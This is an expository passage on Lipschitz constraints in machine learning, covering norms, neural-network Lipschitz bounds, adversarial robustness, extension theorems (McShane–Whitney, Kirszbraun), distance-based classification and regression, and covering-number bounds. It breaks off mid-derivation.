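# Lipschitz constraints on learned functions: approximation power, complexity and robustness

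## What a Lipschitz bound says about a function

A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed number L, moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces it to his 1864 study of Fourier series. About a decade later, he used it to determine when a differential equation $\dot x = f(x)$ has only one solution.

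Machine learning uses a Lipschitz bound for a different purpose, which is to limit what a learned function does between the training examples. A learning program picks one function from a large set of candidates based on those examples, but the examples alone don't limit how the function behaves between them. The bound also shrinks the set of candidates, which has the drawback of ruling out some target functions altogether.

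### The condition, with four examples

For a function f of one variable, the condition is

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y| \quad\text{for every pair } x, y.$$

A function that satisfies this inequality is *L-Lipschitz*, and the smallest L that works is its *Lipschitz constant*, Lip(f). L is only an upper limit, so a 3-Lipschitz function is also 4-Lipschitz. Dividing both sides by |x − y| shows that the straight line through any two points of the graph has a slope between −L and L.

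- For f(x) = 3x every such line has slope 3, so Lip(f) = 3.
- For f(x) = |x| the slopes run from −1 to 1, so Lip(f) = 1, even though the function has no derivative at 0. Corners are fine. Rademacher's theorem adds that a Lipschitz function can have only so many of them: the points without a derivative make up a set of zero volume.
- For f(x) = √x on x ≥ 0 the line from 0 to h has slope √h/h = 1/√h. That is 10 at h = 0.01 and 1,000 at h = 0.000001, so no L works, although the function is perfectly continuous. The trouble is all at zero. On x ≥ 0.01 the same function has constant 5.
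- A step function, equal to 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, changes by 1 between −h and h however small h is. A jump always breaks the condition.

The square root also shows that a Lipschitz constant depends on the region as well as the function. Likewise, x² has constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 but no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without bound.

### Gradients, and the choice of norm

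Learned functions usually take many inputs. With d inputs, x and y are vectors, and a norm $\|x-y\|$ replaces |x − y| as the distance between them. The two most important norms here are the Euclidean norm $\|v\|_2=\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_d^2}$ and the maximum norm $\|v\|_\infty$, the largest absolute value of any entry of v.

If f has a single output and is differentiable on a convex region, its Lipschitz constant there is the largest size of its gradient (strictly, the supremum). Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state this for the Euclidean norm in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) gives a short proof for any norm. Along the straight line from x to y, each small step changes f by at most the gradient's size times the step's length, and adding up the steps gives the upper bound. No smaller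 constant works, because a tiny step in the steepest direction, from a point where the gradient is close to its largest, changes f by nearly that largest size times the step's length. The upper bound requires the straight line to stay inside the region, which convexity guarantees. On a C-shaped region, a function can increase gradually from one tip to the other and so take very different values at the two tips, even if they almost touch.

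When input changes are measured in the maximum norm, the matching size of the gradient is its dual norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is because a change of maximum norm ε can move every input coordinate by ε at once, and in the worst case each moves in the direction that raises f, so the effects add up.

This makes a large difference when d is large. Take

$$f(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_d}{\sqrt d}.$$

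Each partial derivative of f is 1/√d, so the gradient has Euclidean length 1 and f is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. The entries of the gradient sum to d/√d = √d, so f has constant √d in the maximum norm. No function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm can have a larger constant in the maximum norm, because $\|v\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty$ for every v. The constant can also be much smaller than √d. For example, g(x) = x₁ has constant 1 in both norms.

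CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. If every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by 8/255, or about 0.031, the image moves 0.031 in the maximum norm and √d times as far, about 1.739, in the Euclidean norm. A score that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm can therefore change by up to 1.739 even though each colour value changes by only 0.031. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses this conversion between norms to compare methods built for different ones.

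A claim that a function is "1-Lipschitz" is incomplete without a norm. Authors who don't name one usually mean the Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs, as Luo and colleagues do.

### Rules for building functions from other functions

Four rules cover most of what people do with Lipschitz constants.

- *Scaling.* Lip(c·f) = |c|·Lip(f).
- *Sums.* Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g).
- *Maxima and minima.* If f and g are both L-Lipschitz with a single output, so are the functions max(f, g) and min(f, g).
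- *Composition.* Lip(g∘f) ≤ Lip(g)·Lip(f). The first function stretches a distance by at most Lip(f), and the second stretches the result by at most Lip(g).

The rules for sums and compositions give upper bounds, which can be far above the true constant. The functions x and −x each have constant 1, so the sum rule gives a bound of 2, but their sum is zero everywhere and has constant 0. For composition, suppose one map doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and another does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the rule gives a bound of 4, but their composition is the identity, which has constant 1. The bound is too large because the rule multiplies the maximum stretch of each map even when the two maps stretch in different directions.

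Multiplication is missing from the list because a product of Lipschitz functions need not be Lipschitz. For example, the function x is 1-Lipschitz on the real line, but x² is not Lipschitz there.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a composition of simple functions, so the composition rule applies to it directly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes the plain version, in which the basic unit is a neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. In matrix form, it sends x to σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the biases, and σ is the activation, applied to each entry separately. The network feeds each layer's output into the next and usually ends with a linear map that has no activation. Without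 nonlinear activations, the whole network would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant. The most common activation is ReLU, which sends t to max(0, t). The entries of all the W and b are the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

Each piece has a known constant. In a linear step the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, which leaves W(x − y), and the most that W can stretch a vector in the Euclidean norm is its largest singular value, the *spectral norm* ‖W‖. ReLU has constant 1. Other activations need some care: Luo and colleagues show that the logistic sigmoid has constant 1/4 and the softmax 1/2, where earlier papers had used 1 for both, and that the popular GELU slightly exceeds 1, at about 1.13. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_k$ the composition rule then gives the *product bound*

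$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_k\|.$$

The product bound can be very loose for networks with random weights, the state from which training starts. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for wide enough networks without biases, the true Euclidean constant is of order √d times a factor that grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the depth. With the paper's choice of weights, each square hidden matrix has a spectral norm near 2√2, or about 2.8, by standard random-matrix theory. Ten extra layers therefore multiply the product bound by roughly 33,000 but hardly change the true constant. Training changes the weights, so the result covers only untrained networks, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring a large Lipschitz constant from a large product.

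The same theorem shows that the Lipschitz constant of these random networks is of order d in the maximum norm (with the same mild depth factor), compared with √d in the Euclidean norm. Ordinary networks at the start of training therefore show the same √d gap between the norms as the hand-picked sum above. Dirksen and colleagues point out that the maximum norm is often the relevant one for images, since a change can affect every pixel and still be invisible. Networks can also be designed for that norm. Those in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replace the weighted sum with the maximum-norm distance between the input and a stored vector, which makes every layer 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm.

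Some modern networks have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention, the central mechanism of transformers and so of language models, multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its rate of change, like that of x times x, has no upper limit. Standard attention layers are Lipschitz on any bounded region, as Luo and colleagues explain, but the constant grows with the size of the region.

### Learning from examples

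In supervised learning, the program receives a *sample* of n pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each an input and its correct answer. In the theory, these pairs are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The task is regression if the answers are numbers and classification if they are labels such as "cat" or "7". A *loss* function measures how bad a prediction is, for example by its squared difference from the correct answer. The average loss on the sample is the *training error*, and the goal of training is to make it small.

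The goal is a small average loss on new draws from the same distribution as the training data. The *test error*, which is the average loss on examples not used in training, estimates this. The *generalisation gap* is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. A function that has memorised its training sample has a tiny training error and a large gap, which is called overfitting.

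A classifier normally computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score. The prediction jumps when the input crosses from one class's region into another's, so Brau and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be strictly Lipschitz unless it always predicts the same class. The term "Lipschitz classifier" therefore means a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

The *margin* is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. When the sign of a single score decides between two classes, the margin is the absolute value of that score. A big margin means little on its own, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the margin by ten and changes no prediction. By the scaling rule, it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the ratio of the two is the informative quantity. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier,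 a ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 145 per unit of distance.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to change the predicted class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs "adversarial examples" and found them by searching for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, learned to read handwritten digits with 0% training error and 1.64% test error. But changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misread every training image, while larger random noise, 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors.

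Test error alone could not have revealed this, because it averages over typical inputs and the damaging changes are very atypical. Szegedy and colleagues looked for an explanation in the layers by bounding how much each could amplify a change, and the bounds were large. The product of such bounds can greatly overestimate how much the whole network amplifies a change, so the large values allowed for the instability but did not prove its cause. A small bound, however, does rule out such instability wherever the margin is not also small.

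### What L governs

Fix a norm and a value of L, and three things follow.

The Lipschitz bound L limits which targets a function can fit. If two training inputs are a distance δ apart and their targets differ by 2, no function with L below 2/δ can match both. Fitting noisy data exactly requires a large L, because noise gives nearly identical inputs different targets.

L also determines the size of the set of allowed functions. The set is infinite, so mathematicians measure its size at a finite resolution, by the number of small balls needed to cover it (the covering number). A smaller L lowers this number because the values of an L-Lipschitz function at two points a distance h apart can differ by at most Lh, whereas an unrestricted function's values could differ by any amount. With fewer candidates, there is less chance that one fits the sample by luck and fails on new data.

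If a function is L-Lipschitz, changing its input by ε changes its output by at most Lε. For example, if a two-class score is 1-Lipschitz and equals 0.5 at some image, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change its sign, so 0.5 is a certified radius for that prediction.

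## Extending a Lipschitz function from data points to the whole space

Suppose a sample has inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with target values $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a learner wants an L-Lipschitz function that passes through all of them. No such function exists unless

$$|y_i-y_j|\le L\,\rho(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{for every pair } i,j,$$

where ρ is the distance between inputs. This condition involves only the data points, while the function must obey the bound everywhere else too, so it isn't obvious that the condition is enough. For one real output it always is. For several outputs it depends on the norms.

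### One output: the McShane–Whitney formulas

The one-output result holds in any metric space, which is a set with a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. The points need not have coordinates. They can be strings of text, for example, with ρ as the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney published the result in 1934. Whitney's version appeared in a footnote, which *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions* (Gutev, 2026) cites.

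The proof consists of writing down a function that works. In fact there are two, an upper extension u and a lower extension ℓ:

$$u(x)=\min_i\big(y_i+L\,\rho(x,x_i)\big),\qquad \ell(x)=\max_i\big(y_i-L\,\rho(x,x_i)\big).$$

The function u is the minimum of upward-opening cones of slope L, one with its tip at each data point. Each cone is L-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality, so u is too by the rule for minima. At $x_j$ the j-th cone has height $y_j$, so $u(x_j)\le y_j$. The pairwise condition gives $y_i+L\rho(x_j,x_i)\ge y_j$ for every other i, so no cone is below $y_j$ there, and therefore $u(x_j)=y_j$. The same argument works for ℓ, with downward-opening cones and a maximum.

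Every other admissible fit lies between ℓ and u. If f is L-Lipschitz and $f(x_i)=y_i$, then f(x) can exceed $y_i$ by at most $L\rho(x,x_i)$. This holds for every i, so f(x) ≤ u(x), and likewise f(x) ≥ ℓ(x). Every value between ℓ(x) and u(x) is possible, because αu + (1 − α)ℓ is an admissible fit for any α from 0 to 1.

Suppose the data points 0, 1 and 3 on the real line have values 0, 1 and 0. The steepest slope is 1, between the first two points, so L = 1 is the smallest constant that works. At x = 2 the upward cones have heights 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 0 + 1, and the smallest gives u(2) = 1. The downward cones have heights −2, 0 and −1, and the largest gives ℓ(2) = 0. An admissible fit can therefore take any value in [0, 1] at x = 2. With L = 2, the interval widens to [−1, 2].

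The width of the interval depends on x. With L = 1, the function must rise at full slope from 0 to 1, so f(x) = x on that stretch and the interval has zero width. In general, the width is at most 2L times the distance from x to the nearest data point, because that point's two cones alone confine f(x) to an interval of that width. A Lipschitz bound alone therefore guarantees precise predictions only near the data.

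### Several outputs: Kirszbraun's theorem

When each target is a vector with m entries, we can extend each coordinate separately. If every extended coordinate is L-Lipschitz, the squared Euclidean distance between the outputs at x and x' is a sum of m terms, each at most $L^2\rho(x,x')^2$, so the whole map has Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt{m}\,L$.

Applying the formulas to each coordinate can increase the Lipschitz constant by this factor of √m. For example, with L = 1 and a single data point at 0 on the real line whose m target coordinates are all 0, the upper formula gives the map (|x|, …, |x|), which has constant √m. The zero map also fits the data and has constant 0.

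Mojżesz Kirszbraun proved in 1934 that, when both norms are Euclidean, any L-Lipschitz map from a subset of $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$ extends to all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ with the same constant L. Frederick Valentine generalized this in 1945 to Hilbert spaces, which are complete spaces, possibly infinite-dimensional, whose norm comes from an inner product.

The heart of the proof is adding one new point x. Rescale the outputs so that L = 1, and write $r_i=\|x-x_i\|$. The image y of x must lie within $r_i$ of $y_i$ for every i, so the problem is to show that the balls with centres $y_i$ and radii $r_i$ have a common point. With one output the balls are intervals. Any two of them overlap, since $|y_i-y_j|\le\|x_i-x_j\|\le r_i+r_j$, and intervals that overlap in pairs always share a point. Discs in the plane can overlap in pairs and still leave a gap in the middle, so the general case needs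 more than the triangle inequality. Gutev gives a short argument that goes back to Isaac Schoenberg. In outline:

1. Multiply all the radii by a common factor t, and increase t from 0 until the balls first share a point. Call that factor τ and the shared point y. The aim is to show that τ ≤ 1.
2. Consider only the balls that have y on their boundary. Then y is a weighted average of their centres, $y=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Otherwise a small step towards the set of such averages would bring y closer to all these centres at once, and a smaller t would have been enough.
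3. Suppose τ > 1. Then each $y_i$ in the average is farther from y than $x_i$ is from x, while the $y_i$ are no farther from each other than the $x_i$ are. The law of cosines turns these distances into inner products:

$$2\langle y_i-y,\,y_j-y\rangle=\|y_i-y\|^2+\|y_j-y\|^2-\|y_i-y_j\|^2>2\langle x_i-x,\,x_j-x\rangle.$$

4. Multiply by $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ and add over all i and j. The left side becomes $2\|\sum_i\lambda_i(y_i-y)\|^2$, which is 0 by step 2. The right side becomes $2\|\sum_i\lambda_i(x_i-x)\|^2$, which cannot be negative. So 0 would be greater than a non-negative number, and τ > 1 is impossible.

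One extends the function to the whole space by adding a dense sequence of points one at a time and taking limits. Gutev also shows that the extension can stay inside the closed convex hull of the original outputs, the smallest closed convex set containing them. For instance, if the labels are probability vectors, the extended map can return probability vectors everywhere.

This proof doesn't reveal what the finished map looks like. Azagra, Le Gruyer and Mudarra (2018), in *Kirszbraun's theorem via an explicit formula*, supply a formula. Write G for the given map on the set E of data inputs and M for its Lipschitz constant, and define

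$$g(x,y)=\inf_{z\in E}\Big\{\langle G(z),y\rangle+\tfrac M2\|x-z\|^2\Big\}+\tfrac M2\|x\|^2+M\|y\|^2 .$$

The next step is to take the convex envelope of g, the largest convex function (strictly, the largest lower semicontinuous one) that nowhere exceeds g. The envelope's gradient with respect to y at y = 0 is an extension of G with Lipschitz constant M. For the single data point above, with M = 1, g is already convex and this gradient is the zero map, so the formula avoids the error caused by extending each coordinate separately.

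### What goes wrong in other norms

Step 3 of the proof uses inner products in both the input and output spaces. Kirszbraun's theorem can fail when the input norm does not come from an inner product. Gutev gives a counterexample from the textbook literature that uses only three points in the plane.

In the maximum norm, the points (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are at distance 2 from each other and distance 1 from the origin. A map that sends them to the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2 in the Euclidean plane preserves the distances between them, so it is 1-Lipschitz. A 1-Lipschitz extension would have to send the origin to a point within distance 1 of all three corners. But the centre of the triangle is 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each corner, and any other point is farther than that from at least one of them. Every extension therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/√3.

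The loss at a single new point gets somewhat worse with more outputs. For m outputs, the triangle becomes a regular simplex with m + 1 corners. If the new input is at distance 1 from m + 1 data points that are 2 apart from each other, the unavoidable factor is $\sqrt{2m/(m+1)}$, which approaches √2 as m grows.

Extending a map to a whole metric space one coordinate at a time increases its Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most √m. If the number n of data points is small compared with $2^m$, combining both theorems above gives a better bound. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, the n target vectors can be mapped into a space of about log n dimensions while roughly preserving their distances. Extending the map into this smaller space one coordinate at a time contributes a factor of order √(log n). A Kirszbraun extension then maps back to the original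 output space and contributes only a constant factor. The Lipschitz constant therefore increases by a factor of at most order √(log n), regardless of the number of outputs.

Two other cases are simpler. If the *outputs* are measured in the maximum norm, extending each coordinate separately preserves the Lipschitz constant, because the distance between two outputs is the largest difference in any coordinate. If the only allowed outputs are two isolated points, data on the real line that use both values have no Lipschitz extension with any finite constant, because a Lipschitz map from the line to two points must be constant.

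### Classification by extension

An extension theorem also gives a prediction rule, since it assigns outputs to inputs outside the sample. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) built a theory of classification on this idea in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*. They did so because, for strings, graphs or images, choosing a sensible distance is often easier than choosing the inner product that a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, requires.

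With two classes labelled +1 and −1, their *Lipschitz classifier* is the sign of a function f that solves

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{Lip}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Every training point then has a certified radius of at least 1/Lip(f), so minimising the Lipschitz constant maximises a guaranteed distance from the decision boundary. The best possible constant is 2/D, where D is the smallest distance between a positive and a negative training point. The McShane–Whitney formulas attain it, and so does

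$$g(x)=\frac{\rho(x,X^-)-\rho(x,X^+)}{D},$$

where X⁺ and X⁻ are the positive and negative training points and ρ(x, X⁺) is the distance from x to the nearest positive one. The sign of g depends only on which class has the nearest training point. Von Luxburg and Bousquet prove that the average of the upper and lower extensions gives the same classification. The nearest-neighbour rule, one of the oldest heuristics in the field, is thus an exact solution of a large-margin problem. The support vector machine solves the same problem with only linear functions allowed.

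The solution is not unique, and the choice affects predictions. If we relabel the earlier example so that the points 0 and 3 are negative and 1 is positive, then D = 1 and the best constant is 2. Between 0 and 1, every solution that takes the values ±1 at the data points changes sign at 0.5. Between 1 and 3, the lower extension changes sign at 1.5, the average at 2, and the upper extension at 2.5. All three have the same Lipschitz constant and no training errors, so we cannot use either criterion to choose between them.

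Requiring zero training error can also force the Lipschitz constant L to be large. Suppose the examples labelled −1 sit at 0 and those labelled +1 sit at 10, except for one point at 0.01 mislabelled +1. An exact fit needs L = 2/0.01 = 200, whereas accepting one error brings L down to 0.2. Von Luxburg and Bousquet allow such errors but add a penalty for them to the objective. The problem remains manageable because the objective depends on f only through its values at the training points and its Lipschitz constant. A linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) finds the best values, and the McShane–Whitney formulas extend them to the whole space. Von Luxburg and Bousquet warn that this procedure can overfit because it searches through all Lipschitz functions, and they suggest restricting the search to a smaller set.

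Their method penalizes the size of each violation rather than the number of misclassified points, and it needs exact nearest neighbours, which can mean comparing a new input with the whole sample. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, address both points. They choose which training points to misclassify by balancing the number of errors against L, and they predict from approximate nearest neighbours. The speed of this method depends on the *doubling dimension* of the data, which is at most k if every ball can be covered by $2^k$ balls of half its radius. It can be small even when the inputs have many coordinates, for example when they lie along a smooth curve. For more than two classes, *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) gives each class a score equal to minus the distance to its nearest training example. Each score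 is 1-Lipschitz, and the nearest neighbour's class again has the highest score.

### Regression: smooth the labels, then extend

With real-valued targets, noise makes an exact fit even less attractive. In *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension*, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2017) therefore first replace the labels $y_i$ with the closest values $z_i$ that satisfy $|z_i-z_j|\le L\rho(x_i,x_j)$ for every pair. They then extend the $z_i$ to new inputs. They choose $L$ by minimising the training error plus a bound on the generalisation gap.

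The first stage is a linear program for absolute error and a quadratic program for squared error. It is difficult to solve because it has one constraint for each pair of examples, or about 500,000 for a thousand examples. Gottlieb and colleagues keep only the pairs that form the edges of a *spanner*, a sparse network in which the shortest route between any two points is at most 1 + δ times their true distance. If the values satisfy the Lipschitz bound with constant L along every edge, adding up the changes along a route shows that they satisfy it with constant (1 + δ)L between all pairs. For a fixed precision and doubling dimension, this reduces the running time from order n³ to order n(log n)³. The hidden constant factor grows exponentially with the doubling dimension, so the saving depends on that dimension being low.

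For a new input x, the second stage looks for the value y that needs the least slope:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \max_i \frac{|y-z_i|}{\rho(x,x_i)}.$$

Two data points determine y, one pulling it up and the other pulling it down with equal slope. Trying every pair takes about n² steps. The faster method rounds the labels to a grid, finds an approximate nearest neighbour for each grid value, and tries only pairs of these neighbours. Its running time grows like log n, again for fixed precision and dimension. With this faster method, each prediction is close to the value of some L-Lipschitz function, but Gottlieb and colleagues note that there may be no single such function that fits the predictions at all new inputs.

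Zaichyk, Biess and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Kirszbraun extension with applications to regression*, apply the same two stages to vector-valued targets. Methods for several outputs mostly split the problem into separate one-output problems, which can incur the √m loss. Kirszbraun's theorem lets them treat the output as a single vector instead. Smoothing now means solving

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i\|y_i-z_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_i-z_j\|\le L\|x_i-x_j\|\ \text{ for all } i,j,$$

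and predicting means finding a common point of the balls with centres $z_i$ and radii $L\|x-x_i\|$. The theorem guarantees that such a point exists.

Both algorithms use multiplicative weights, a technique that replaces many hard constraints by one weighted average of them. In the prediction step, every training point starts with the same weight. Each round then does three things:

- It averages the $z_i$, giving more influence to points with large weights and to points near x.
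- If the average falls outside the ball of x's nearest neighbour, it moves the average back to the edge of that ball.
- It raises the weights most for the labels that the current guess violates most.

After about 16 ln(n)/ε² rounds, the mean of all the guesses satisfies every constraint up to a factor of 1 + ε. With d inputs and m outputs, one prediction takes time of order nd + nm·log(n)/ε². Smoothing is slower and, for fixed precision, takes roughly n³ time with all the pairwise constraints, or $n^{3/2}$ with a spanner. Zaichyk and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose interior-point solver takes about n⁴ time for smoothing.

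Their experiments fitted x³ and sin x on the interval from −2π to 2π, using between 20 and 1,000 training points. For x³ with 200 points, the new algorithm took 1.63 seconds to smooth the data, compared with 767 seconds for MATLAB's interior-point solver. With 500 points, MATLAB's solver failed to finish within twelve hours. The new algorithm smoothed 1,000 points in 45 seconds and then needed about 0.009 seconds per prediction.

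The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. On x³, the new method's mean squared test error was about 0.3 to 0.5 for samples of 100 points or more, whereas the general solver's was above 9,000 for samples of 100 and 200. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 8,800, the average of x⁶ on that interval. The general solver evidently failed to solve the problem, and the accuracy gap reflects that failure rather than a weakness of a rival regression method. Both test functions have only one output, for which the McShane–Whitney formulas already provide a lossless extension. The experiments therefore support the claim about speed but don't test whether treating several outputs jointly improves predictions.

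### Absolutely minimal extensions

Even with the smallest possible L, more than one L-Lipschitz function usually fits the data. A drawback of the McShane–Whitney formulas is that they use the full slope L even where the nearby data don't require it. In the example with values 0, 1 and 0 at the points 0, 1 and 3, the first two points force L = 1, but a slope of −1/2 would be enough to get from 1 to 3. The upper extension keeps rising after x = 1, reaching 1.5 at x = 1.5, and then falls at slope −1. The average of the upper and lower extensions is flat from 1 to 1.5, falls at slope −1 until 2.5, and is flat again until 3.

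An *absolutely minimal extension* avoids this by applying the minimality requirement locally. In every open region V that contains no data points, the function's Lipschitz constant must be no larger than that of its values on the boundary of V. This means that changing the function inside V while keeping its boundary values cannot make it less steep. In the example, the function between 0 and 3 must therefore consist of straight lines joining neighbouring data points.

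Gunnar Aronsson introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Robert Jensen proved in 1993 that on a bounded region of Euclidean space, Lipschitz boundary values have exactly one absolutely minimal extension. Where a real-valued f is twice differentiable, the condition becomes a differential equation,

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=0.$$

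It requires the steepness of f to stay constant along a path of steepest ascent.

On a graph where some vertices have labels and the rest need predictions, the condition is simpler. At each unlabelled vertex, the steepest climb to a neighbour must equal the steepest descent to one. This is the least-slope rule that Gottlieb and colleagues apply to a single new point, but here it holds at all the unlabelled vertices simultaneously, so the predictions form one function. If all edges have the same length, each predicted value is halfway between the largest and smallest values among its neighbours. The more familiar method, minimising the sum of squared differences along edges, sets each predicted value to the average of its neighbours' values. Replacing the squares with p-th powers and letting p go to infinity gives the absolutely minimal extension, because the largest differences dominate the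 sum.

Local minimality requires more computation. On a graph with n vertices and M edges, an algorithm can find an extension with the smallest overall constant in expected time proportional to the size of the graph, while finding the absolutely minimal extension takes roughly n·M steps. The absolutely minimal extension still passes through every label exactly, so noisy labels need smoothing first.

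## How many Lipschitz functions there are

Infinitely many L-Lipschitz functions usually pass through the same data points, but most of them differ only slightly. A learner that needs predictions only to within ε can treat functions that close together as one, which leaves a finite number. *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959) established the study of how this number grows as ε shrinks.

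The class to count consists of the L-Lipschitz functions on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with values between −1 and 1. The maximum norm measures the distance between inputs, because it makes the counting simplest. The distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values,

$$\|f-g\|=\max_x|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

### Covering, packing and bits

The ε-ball around a function g contains every function within distance ε of g. The *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-balls that together contain the whole class, and the *metric entropy* is its logarithm, $H(\varepsilon)=\log_2 N(\varepsilon)$. Many authors use the natural logarithm instead, which multiplies the entropy by about 0.69.

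With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a function to accuracy ε. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a numbered list of the N(ε) balls. To describe f, the sender transmits the number of a ball containing f, which takes H(ε) bits (rounded up), and the receiver looks up the ball's centre. No other code can use fewer bits, because B bits allow only $2^B$ messages, and so the receiver can produce at most $2^B$ functions. If every f in the class is within ε of one of these functions, then the balls around them cover the class, so $2^B\ge N(\varepsilon)$.

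*Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (Lanthaler, 2024) applies this argument to neural networks by treating the stored weights as the message. An architecture that can approximate every function in a class to accuracy ε needs at least H(ε) bits to store its weights, whatever its activation function.

The *packing number* M(ε) is the largest number of functions in the class that are all more than ε apart. It brackets the covering number:

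$$M(2\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon)\le M(\varepsilon).$$

The first inequality holds because an ε-ball cannot contain two functions more than 2ε apart, so each function in the packing must lie in a different ball. The second holds because every function in the class is within ε of some member of a packing of the largest possible size, since otherwise it could be added to that packing. The ε-balls around the members therefore cover the class. Constructing a cover thus gives an upper bound on the entropy, and constructing a packing gives a lower bound.

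### Functions of one variable

Assume that 1/ε and L/ε are whole numbers. A cover comes from snapping each function to a grid:

1. Cut [0, 1] into L/ε cells of length ε/L.
2. At the midpoint of each cell, round f to the nearest multiple of ε.
3. Let g take that rounded value throughout the cell.

Rounding changes the value by at most ε/2. Between the midpoint and any other point of the cell, f changes by at most L · ε/(2L) = ε/2, so g is within ε of f everywhere. (The function g has jumps, but nothing requires the centre of a ball to be Lipschitz.)

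It remains to count the possible g. In the first cell there are 2/ε + 1 levels to choose from. Neighbouring midpoints are ε/L apart, so f changes by at most ε between them, and the rounded value goes up one level, goes down one level or stays put. Hence

$$N(\varepsilon)\le\Big(\frac2\varepsilon+1\Big)\,3^{L/\varepsilon-1}.$$

For L = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 21 · 3⁹⁹ functions, or about 161 bits.

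Hirshberg (2025), in the lecture slides *Covering Numbers*, reduces the options per step from three to two by replacing the flat pieces of plain snapping with a zigzag line of slope ±L. The line starts within ε of f(0). In each cell, it goes up if f at the far end of the cell is at or above the line's current height, and down otherwise. The line then stays within ε of f. There are 1/ε possible starting heights, so the bound becomes $(1/\varepsilon)\,2^{L/\varepsilon}$, or about 103 bits in the example.

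Few more bits can be saved. Two different zigzags that start at the same height are 2ε apart one grid step after they separate, so no single approximation can be closer than ε to both. In the example, 2¹⁰⁰ zigzags start at height 0, and about 46% of them stay between −1 and 1. Describing them to any accuracy finer than 0.1 therefore takes at least 98 bits.

### Functions of d variables

For a lower bound in d dimensions, divide the cube into cells of side 2ε/L, assuming again that they fit exactly. There are $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ of them. In the cell with centre c, place the bump

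$$\psi_c(x)=\max\big(0,\ \varepsilon-L\|x-c\|_\infty\big),$$

which has height ε at the centre, falls with slope L and reaches zero at the cell's edge. Point each bump up or down, independently of the others.

Every function built this way is L-Lipschitz. This is clear when x and y are in the same cell. If they are in different cells, the function is zero where the straight line from x to y leaves x's cell and where it enters y's cell. The function changes at a rate of at most L along the parts of the line inside these two cells, and those parts don't overlap, so its values at x and y differ by at most L‖x − y‖.

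With two choices per cell there are

$$2^{(L/2\varepsilon)^d}$$

functions. Any two of them have opposite bumps in at least one cell, and at its centre they differ by 2ε. One detail needs care: the zero function is at distance exactly ε from all of them, so a single ball of radius ε contains the whole collection. At any smaller radius, each function needs a ball of its own. The entropy is therefore at least $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ at every accuracy finer than ε.

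Snapping gives the matching upper bound. Use cells of side ε/L, round f at their centres, and visit the cells in an order where each shares a face with the one before, as a lawnmower goes up and down a lawn. Consecutive centres are ε/L apart, so there are still at most three options per step, and

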